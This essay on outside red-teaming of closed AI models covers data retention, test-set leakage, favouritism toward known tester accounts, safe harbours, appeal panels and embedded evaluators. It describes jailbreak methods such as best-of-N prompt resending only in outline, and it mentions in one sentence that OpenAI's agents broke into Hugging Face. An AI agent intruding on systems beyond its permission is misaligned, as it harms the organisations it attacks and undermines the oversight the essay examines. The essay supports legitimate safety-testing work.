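Suppose a university lab has spent a year writing 200 biology questions that have never appeared online, and has found a jailbreak it hasn't published. It tries both on a closed model, using an account in the lab's name. The table lists what a developer could learn from such accounts.

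| What the account reveals | Who could use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's name and employer | Enforcement staff and lawyers | Link the tester's accounts, or treat a known critic differently |
| Prompts, including failed attacks | Staff who build classifiers | Collect examples of what attackers try |
| Private test questions | Teams that train or filter models | Prepare the next model for those questions |
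| Unpublished methods | The developer's own researchers | Block the jailbreak, or publish on it first |
| Flaws in other organisations' systems | A thief or a dishonest employee | Attack the owner before it fixes the flaw |
| Early signs of a serious finding | Product, legal and press staff | Fix the problem, prepare a reply, or press the tester to wait |

Some of these uses would benefit the public. If the lab's jailbreak gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, the developer should block it the same day, even if the lab hasn't finished its paper. Records of flaws in other organisations' systems are more troubling, because the owners may not know the developer has them. A penetration tester who pastes a client's unpatched code into a prompt leaves a copy of it on servers the client doesn't control.

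Developers do limit who can read these records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which concerns its most capable models, explains that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These limits protect red-teamers much less than they protect a customer such as a bank, because red-teamers often trigger automated flags on purpose and a bank rarely triggers them at all.

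### Thirty days, with exceptions

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day limit for storing API prompts and answers, but Anthropic may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Jailbreak prompts about biology may well fall under both companies' exceptions.

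Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats on consumer accounts for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

Some API customers have zero data retention, but in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for these models, though customers who want zero data retention can keep using older ones. Anthropic says it needs the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps making small changes to a prompt and resending it, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. Red-teamers use the same technique, so the rule is partly meant to detect behavior they share with attackers.

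Testers can't avoid the rule by going through a cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer selects a setting under which AWS retains data and shares it with the model's provider. Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't hold a full copy, but testers can't count on Amazon to keep their questions from Anthropic.

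Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also requires retention. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Now, an organisation that has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme without retention, but only for its own internal work. Anthropic offers this exemption to eligible customers for a limited time, until it finishes a system that lets them store the data themselves. That system is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make retention difficult. A lab that only wants to keep its test questions secret may not fit that description, though a hospital with patient records easily would.

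OpenAI approves trusted access and zero data retention separately. Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention by default, so OpenAI keeps the ordinary 30-day logs for members who haven't obtained it elsewhere. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. A reviewer who mistook a red-teaming study for an attack could plausibly start that process.

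Anthropic's paid jailbreak bounty has the broadest terms. Participants agree that everything they submit may be "used, stored, shared, and/or published by Anthropic indefinitely", for purposes that include safety research and model development. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks so that it can fix them, and it has to be able to train on a jailbreak to defend against it. The right to publish is harder to justify, since participants can't publish their own jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. The terms also cover data sent to Anthropic's products in connection with the bounty, which seems to include failed attempts. Testers who want to write about a promising method therefore have reason to hesitate before trying it in the bounty.

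### Whether flagged prompts become training data

What Anthropic learns from a tester's data depends on the type of account. Anthropic uses chats it has flagged for safety review for "model improvement" even if the user has opted out of training, according to a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The company's stated aims are to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies and advance safety research. In a separate notice about training, Anthropic lists inputs and outputs flagged for policy violations among its sources of training data.

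That privacy policy doesn't apply where Anthropic handles data on behalf of commercial customers. In *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic promises not to train on chats from its API and business plans unless the customer joins a data-sharing programme, opts in some other way or reports the material. Clicking the thumbs-down button counts as a report. A tester who switches to a commercial account to keep their questions out of training could therefore still let Anthropic train on one by giving a bad answer a thumbs-down.

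Since March 2023, OpenAI has not used API data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. In *Security & privacy*, OpenAI promises individual users a choice over whether their data is used for training. It states no exception for flagged prompts in either case, which makes its position clearer than Anthropic's position on consumer accounts.

A developer's staff can learn from prompts even if the developer promises not to train on them. A reviewer who reads the lab's 200 questions could write a new filter rule, or ask a colleague to collect training examples on the same topics. The next model could then do better on the lab's test, even though none of the lab's text entered a training set. A lab negotiating terms should therefore ask what reviewers may do with questions they have read, as well as whether the developer trains on them.

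### What zero data retention leaves visible

Zero data retention prevents the storage of a tester's prompts, but they can still be screened. OpenRouter warns its customers that some classifiers run while a prompt is still in memory, so a prompt can trigger a flag even if nobody stores it. Anthropic also applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement to customers with zero data retention, and may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

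Zero data retention also doesn't cover some of the most convenient tools for running tests. OpenAI's API services for running evaluations, uploading files and sending prompts in bulk are all ineligible, and OpenAI stores what testers put there until they delete it. If the lab uploaded its 200 questions to the evaluation service, it would give OpenAI the whole test as a single file. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API even if the customer has a zero data retention agreement. Its standard agreement also excludes beta products and Workbench, a tool for trying out prompts.

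Deleting the text of conversations can hurt a tester too. If the developer flags an account but has no record of the conversation, its reviewers can't see that the dangerous request was one of 200 numbered test questions. The tester has to keep its own logs and be willing to share some of them when it appeals.

### Questions the developer has already seen

If a developer prepares a model for specific questions, the model's later scores will overstate how safe it is. Suppose an outside lab's test contains 200 requests that a model should refuse, and the model refuses 120 of them, or 60%. The developer's reviewers see 50 of the 80 requests that got through and block them, along with close rewordings. When the lab repeats the test, the model refuses 170, or 85%. It may still refuse only 60% of dangerous requests that nobody at the developer has read.

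Engineers who fix every failure they see will produce this result even if the developer never meant to cheat, and the product will be slightly safer afterwards. But the 85% is misleading if someone presents it as an estimate of how the model handles biology in general.

A lab can check for this by splitting the 200 questions at random, sending 100 in the spring and keeping the rest offline. In the autumn it would send both halves to the new model. If the model refused 85 of the questions sent in spring and 65 of those held back, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the model refused 85 of each, the developer's improvement would have carried over to questions the developer had never seen.

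Holding questions back makes the first result less precise. With a refusal rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 200 questions and 10 for 100. Once the lab sends the second half, it also needs new questions for the next round. And a gap between the two halves' results wouldn't show how the old questions got out, since a student, for example, might have posted them online.

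Under Anthropic's terms, private test questions from a consumer account could enter training. The terms aren't evidence that any test set has been used this way, or that a published score rose as a result. For API accounts, the companies promise not to train directly on prompts without permission, so the remaining worry is what people do after reading them.

### Accounts the developer recognises

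A developer could also leave the model unchanged and treat the tester's account better than other accounts. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test from the prompts, because many testers' accounts are labelled. Participants in Anthropic's bounty register with a HackerOne address and use a separate model alias, and projects that use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber connect from approved internet addresses.

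Developers already openly vary what accounts receive. Approval for Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program loosens a model's safeguards, while repeated risky prompts can tighten them. These open differences are more likely than fraud to cause wrong results. A researcher who measures refusals from a trusted-access account may report that a model is far more willing to write exploits than it is for the public. At OpenAI, the researcher can easily check for this by sending the same prompts with and without Daybreak, which is off by default and which users can switch on for individual requests.

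Secret favouritism would be harder to find. The lab could send 500 prompts from its known account and the same 500 from an account that the developer couldn't connect with it, alternating between them so that a model update would affect both. If the model refused 90% of the prompts from the known account and 80% from the other, the 10-point gap would be well outside the margin of error of about 4 points. But the known account might face stricter safeguards because it has a longer history of flags. The lab would need to give both accounts similar histories, or repeat the comparison with several accounts of each kind.

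Nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published terms shows that either company has secretly given an evaluator a safer version of a model, but outsiders have little ability to rule it out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible and call the lowest the peak of current practice. A published safety test therefore still relies partly on the developer's word that the tester and the public were using the same system.

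### Storage the customer controls

Both companies have designed systems that look for misuse over time without letting their staff read customers' prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which records can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software examines a moving window of recent activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026.

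OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems compare related requests, then send OpenAI only an alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversation when appealing. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August. It has since added the system to its API documentation and requires it for any GPT-6 Cyber project that uses zero data retention.

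Neither announcement gives results, such as how many attacks the system missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Anthropic quotes many satisfied companies, but they mostly approve of who holds the data, which isn't evidence that the monitoring works.

Either system would make it much harder for the developer's staff to read the lab's 200 questions, which would help keep them from leaking. But the developer's computers would still process the questions, and the developer would still know whose account they came from, so it could still give that account special treatment.

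The system also takes money and time to use. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move out the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must also provide staff to handle the alerts. A bank already has people who do this kind of work, but a three-person lab running jailbreaks could receive thousands of alerts, nearly all of them about its own tests.

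Sending alerts to the customer works best when the person who reviews them isn't the person who caused them. A bank's security team can investigate a trader, but in a tiny red-teaming group the reviewer may have written the prompt, and an impostor would clear their own alerts just as an honest researcher would. OpenAI avoids this problem by receiving a signal itself, which it can use in enforcement decisions. But a tester could then be penalized over an alert labelled "biology, severe" before anyone at OpenAI had seen the conversation that explained it.

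People on consumer plans, including independent testers with a ChatGPT subscription, get neither system's protection for their chats. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system covers eligible business and API customers, and that zero data retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

### Sealed test environments

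A more ambitious approach would hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the tester. It relies on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor would first produce a signed statement of which program was running, so that both sides could confirm it was the one they had agreed on. The developer would then load the model, and the tester would load the questions. The program would release only the results that both sides had approved.

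This prevents leaks very well when the questions are fixed. Red teaming is more difficult, because a tester has to read each answer before deciding what to try next. The program could show the answers only to the tester, but then the developer couldn't see what the tester was doing with a powerful model. That kind of access would be extremely valuable to an impostor. The developer could limit the number of prompts or vet the tester more strictly, but either restriction would make the test less like a real attack.

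A sealed environment may also differ from the public product, which includes classifiers and account-level checks as well as the model. Unless the developer loads these too, the tester will learn about the model's training but not about the safeguards an attacker would meet. The signed statement can identify which copy of the model was tested, but the tester also needs evidence that the public service uses the same one. The engineering work and specialised hardware would be worthwhile for a government institute with secret weapons questions, but excessive for a student comparing refusals in two languages.

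Having evaluators work in the developer's offices is a simpler way to protect the company's secrets, because they can examine sensitive systems without taking copies home. It does little to protect the tester's secrets if the tests run on company machines, and it doesn't guarantee full access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they couldn't send prompts to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

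### Accounts the developer doesn't know about

The simplest way for a tester to find out how a model responds to the public is to open an ordinary account and send the prompts without mentioning an institution. The developer can still see the prompts, but it has no institution's name that would lead it to treat the account differently.

Under current rules, testers who stay anonymous give up almost every protection they could have. Jailbreaking requires permission, and testers reveal who they are when they ask for it. Anonymous testers also can't study the trusted-access tiers, because joining them requires an identity or business check.

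Repeated jailbreak attempts can lead the developer to tighten the safeguards on a tester's account, so it may soon stop behaving like an ordinary user's. Spreading the prompts over several accounts would delay this, but Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, and the activity would look even more like an organised attack.

A developer could make unannounced testing possible by agreeing to it in general without learning the details. It might allow an outside organisation to run 20 accounts over a year, up to a fixed number of prompts on agreed subjects. The organisation would keep the list of accounts. The developer would flag, restrict and ban these accounts like any others, and each ban would help show how well its safeguards work. If a banned user claimed to be a tester, the developer could ask the organisation to confirm it.

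The developer would have to accept that some of the jailbreaks on its platform came from people whose names it didn't know, and that it couldn't ask them for an explanation until after it had acted. It could reduce the danger by excluding the most hazardous biology questions and any agent with internet access. Those exclusions would rule out some of the most important tests, but testers could still compare refusals across languages and test how a chatbot responds to someone talking about self-harm.

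## Safe harbours and independent judges of disputes

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises to people who test released models in good faith, a more modest request than allowing unannounced testing. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Both would cover research into any flaw in a model, including answers that the usage policy forbids.

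### What the 2024 proposal contains

The legal promise concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone for using its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. It's unclear how either law applies to jailbreaks, and few researchers can afford a court case to settle the question. Under the draft promise, the developer would treat the research as authorised, bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

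A developer can give up only its own right to sue. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, so Longpre and colleagues also want governments to issue guidelines and, where necessary, pass laws to protect people who red-team models for illegal content.

Under the technical promise, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would not restrict a study because its findings might hurt the company. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

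In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had put in scope, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that they could normally publish, whereas the private jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow publication without consent.

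Longpre and colleagues would prefer developers to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who counts as a researcher, and suggest trying this through the National AI Research Resource. Each organisation would receive its own API keys and choose which researchers could use them, but it would have to answer for any misuse. Meta set a precedent when it gave academics access to social media data through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues warn that their proposal could fail if developers picked only a few partners or left out their critics.

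A developer that wanted to keep control could instead review researchers after a flag. They would register their plans in advance, and the developer would check a flagged account against three criteria:

1. The account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution.
2. The violations fit the topic and dates in the plan.
3. The researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early.

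If an account passed its checks but still worried the developer, the developer could suspend it and explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days. The developer could also ask the department head whether the institution supported the work.

The first criterion is a serious weakness because it would exclude independent researchers, who already have the fewest ways to get permission. Reid Southen, the artist whose suspensions by Midjourney are the paper's main example, apparently would not have met it.

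### What came of the proposal

Eight of the researchers behind the proposal announced an open letter supporting it in a March 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By then, two companies had policies that partly met the proposal. OpenAI had extended its promise not to sue to cover research on model safety, but had not clearly permitted jailbreaking. Cohere allowed deliberate "adversarial attacks" on its API if testers reported what they found, but did not explicitly promise legal protection.

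Even if OpenAI's 2024 promise not to sue still holds, the company currently bans unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher could lose their account for a test that the promise covers.

In June 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201, part of US copyright law, for people investigating bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests every three years, refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' control over their platforms and not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have prevented the bans, which supports the case for a technical safe harbour.

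*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* backed safe harbours for outside evaluators in 2025, comparing them to the protections security researchers have. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended a more cautious version. They worried about a "liability gap", in which an audited model causes harm and neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible. Their safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions, but they would have to follow published rules of engagement, disclose flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, the tester would have to show they had met these conditions.

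Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal also made protection depend on the researcher's conduct. Brundage and colleagues mainly add an outside body that would set professional standards for auditors. A safe harbour could then refer to those standards. They also point out that developers needn't wait for legislation. A company could use its own website to publish permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

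HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. Those companies agree to treat good-faith tests of their AI systems as authorised, not to sue, and to relax terms of service that would forbid the work.

The strongest written promise is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must ensure that qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Signatories are also asked to give outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse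 confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Signatories also agree not to train on the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta refused. Banning an evaluator's account would seem to count as technical retaliation, which the code forbids, so the code comes close to what researchers asked for in 2024. But it protects only evaluators whom the company has selected under its own published criteria, so a doctoral student who opens an account and starts jailbreaking can't rely on it.

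American state laws do less for testers. Kalkar and colleagues survey the laws and bills on independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California passed a framework in September 2026 for recognising verification organisations, but developers don't have to use them. In Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in civil cases, so the legal benefit goes to the company being tested. None of the provisions in the survey would stop a developer from closing a tester's account.

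The table compares the promises.

| Promise | Lawsuits | Account bans | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Researchers on model safety, especially academics |
| Cohere, 2024 | No explicit promise | Adversarial tests allowed if reported | API users |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Covered for ordinary security flaws | Not covered | People who report those flaws |
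| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Covered | Some relief from terms of service | Testers of companies that adopt it |
| EU code of practice | Covered | Apparently covered | Evaluators chosen by a signatory |
| US federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Not covered | Licensed verification organisations |

### How anyone would know a tester's good faith

A safe harbour judged on conduct avoids the need to guess a tester's intentions. The developer can check whether the tester reported the flaw, waited the agreed time and kept dangerous details out of the publication. These checks work well for testers who find a flaw. A tester who tries 2,000 jailbreaks without success has many flags and nothing to report, so a missing report can't count as evidence of bad faith. A registered plan matters most for testers in that position.

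Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the legal safe harbour is that the company must not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith. Otherwise it could promise to protect good-faith researchers and then treat an embarrassing publication as proof of bad faith. In a lawsuit, a court would at least examine that decision. The technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts, needs an independent judge even more, because few people will sue over a closed chatbot account, and a judgment could come years after the study was due.

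### Whether an impostor could use the protection

Lawsuits do little to deter the most dangerous attackers. A foreign spy agency isn't worried that Anthropic will sue it for breaking the terms of service, so a promise not to sue honest researchers gives it almost nothing. Longpre and colleagues cite an earlier proposal for social media research, which argued that protecting researchers would enable no more misuse than not protecting them, if the protection depended on a later review of their conduct. This argument is persuasive for protection from lawsuits.

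The argument is less persuasive for bans, because delaying a suspension gives an attacker more time. Suppose a developer gives registered researchers two days to explain a flag before it suspends them, and an impostor uses those days to send another 500 dangerous requests. If the safeguards refused 82.9% of them, the rate SecureBio found for GPT-6 Astra, the impostor would get about 85 answers. Someone who had already found a working jailbreak could get far more.

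The developer could prevent most of this by switching off only the flagged subject during the inquiry, rather than the whole account. A biology red-teamer would lose two days of biology testing but could keep working on everything else, and an impostor would gain very little.

Calling the researcher's institution would also help. Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out the vast majority of malicious actors, which is plausible for people who invent an affiliation. It would also catch someone using a real researcher's stolen key, because the researcher would say that the prompts weren't theirs. It would fail if the institution supported the dangerous work, since a military laboratory, for example, would still confirm that its employee is a scientist.

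### Protection from bans and real-time blocking

A developer could offer a technical safe harbour without switching off any classifiers. It could block a registered researcher's dangerous prompts but leave the account open, as credit card companies routinely decline a suspicious payment without closing the account.

The 2024 proposal is ambiguous about this. Its draft promise covers penalties against accounts, but elsewhere Longpre and colleagues write about protecting researchers from "moderation or suspension", and the Knight post includes limits on how many requests a researcher may send. A developer could reasonably refuse to exempt researchers from moderation if the exemption would let anyone with a university email address get instructions for growing a pathogen.

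Testers who study the blocking itself would lose nothing. Others need to find out what the model would produce if the classifier failed, so they need a version with fewer safeguards. The developer has good reason to vet them much more strictly than someone who only wants to keep their account.

### Who pays for the vetting

Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for research credits in a week. If 2,000 people applied for protection and each application took two hours to check, reviewing them would take more than two full-time staff a year. Longpre and colleagues think universities would probably do this work in exchange for wider access. A computer science department that wants to red-team models may agree, but the proposal also makes the university responsible for misuse of its keys. The university's lawyers would want to know how much a stolen key could cost, and might well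 refuse.

Developers could pay universities directly, but a university that depended on the money might hesitate to approve a hostile study. To avoid this kind of conflict in the evaluation of AI systems, Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them. They compare letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the result.

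The same fund could pay for vetting researchers, although Kalkar and colleagues didn't design it for that. The fund would need legislation to make companies contribute. Until then, the cheapest option is to vet fewer people. Someone who compares how politely a model refuses in different languages may need only an identity check and a short plan, but a tester who wants detailed biology answers should expect several people to review the application.

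### Who could judge a disputed flag

If a developer suspends a registered researcher and the two sides disagree about whether the researcher's prompts were part of the study, five kinds of judge could hear the dispute.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's enforcement team | Has all the logs and can act within minutes | Would be reviewing its own decision |
| Separate team at the developer | Has the logs but didn't make the decision | Works for the company under test |
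| University or nonprofit | Understands research methods | May depend on the developer's money or access |
| Government institute | Can handle very dangerous material | Has few staff and may face political pressure |
| Independent verification body | Could have legal power to settle disputes | Few exist, and none has this job yet |

No outside panel can meet quickly enough to stop an attack at 3 a.m., so the developer's enforcement team has to make the first decision. A separate team could then review the case within a few days. The developer's own red-teamers would be good candidates because they do similar work, though the tester's findings might embarrass their colleagues.

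Each kind of outside judge could be biased in a different way. A university that approved the researcher's plan has an interest in defending that approval, so another institution should hear the appeal. A government institute could judge whether a biology answer was dangerous without showing it to a panel of academics. But the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers for early access to their models, and its own cyber tests accidentally targeted outsiders in July 2026. It couldn't judge a dispute over an incident like that because it would be a party to it. A government might also be reluctant to restore the account of a foreign scientist or a political critic.

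Kalkar and colleagues describe the most detailed design for an independent judge, although it concerns access to information. If a verification organisation asks for evidence and the company objects, the company must propose an alternative. An arbitration authority then makes a final, legally binding decision. If the findings themselves are disputed, they are reviewed by a panel of other qualified evaluators who had no part in the original work. If the evidence is still missing, the evaluator may report that it was insufficient, so the company can't get a favourable result by withholding records.

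Disputes over bans need a similar rule for missing evidence. Ruling for the user by default, as Appeals Centre Europe often does, would be risky if someone might have used the account for weapons research. If the developer won't show the panel its evidence, a better default would be to restore ordinary access, keep the dangerous subject blocked and remove the violation from the researcher's record.

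An outside body could keep its caseload manageable by hearing only appeals from red-teamers with a registered plan. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, too many for any outside body to hear. If one in 1,000 came from these red-teamers, there would be about 400 cases. At five hours each, two full-time reviewers could handle them in six months. The one-in-1,000 share is made up, but the restriction would clearly remove most of the work.

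The most practical way to settle a disputed suspension is for the developer to decide quickly, have another of its teams review the decision, and let registered researchers who still disagree appeal to an outside panel. The panel should be able to order the developer to restore ordinary access, and it should publish anonymised decisions so that other testers know what they can safely do. Developers will object to an outsider forcing them to serve someone they distrust. They could keep the right to suspend the person again, but only if they found new evidence.

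### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, two leading developers offered outsiders a different kind of access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access in an essay reported on September 12 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too.

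Anthropic has begun to carry this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during the summer.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms for contracts with such evaluators. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request for more. The contract would include a safe harbour from lawsuits for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another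 oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

Publication is the most contentious part. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, their agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower right for Anthropic, which could remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to someone else, but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions, which would at least warn readers.

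Payment is another problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, which includes red teaming and testing safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its evaluation team may not be, and Accenture also makes money by helping other organisations adopt AI.

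None of this directly helps someone red-teaming from an ordinary account. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how developers use AI internally, and their minimum scope doesn't include decisions about customers' accounts. But evaluators who already have access to the company's systems could check those decisions with fairly little effort. If they re-examined a random 400 bans that the developer had upheld on appeal and disagreed with 20, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A second sample could cover accounts with research credits. The evaluators could publish the error rates without publishing anyone's prompts, which would give outsiders figures that the enforcement team hadn't calculated itself.

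### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn much of what they know by talking to its staff, and a dispute at OpenAI suggests that this can be risky for the staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, October 1, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

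ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say publicly what the three researchers had shared.

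The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account of the firings in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

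Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document the evaluator wasn't supposed to have. A company can also apply a real confidentiality rule more harshly to people whose opinions it dislikes. To tell what happened, someone would need to see the messages, the policy, the agreement with METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. None of this is public, so the case isn't good evidence that OpenAI punishes people for cooperating with evaluators.

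It could discourage cooperation anyway. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely about safety. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that staff might censor themselves around evaluators, or accidentally disclose things outside the assessment's scope. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may refer every question to the legal department.

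The terms that Charnock and colleagues propose mostly protect the evaluator. Staff also need protection, which could be fairly simple. The contract could name the subjects employees may discuss freely and the documents they need approval to share. A named person would have to answer requests for approval within a day or two. If the company accused an employee of sharing too much, the oversight body that receives the evaluators' most serious concerns could examine the messages before the company dismissed anyone.
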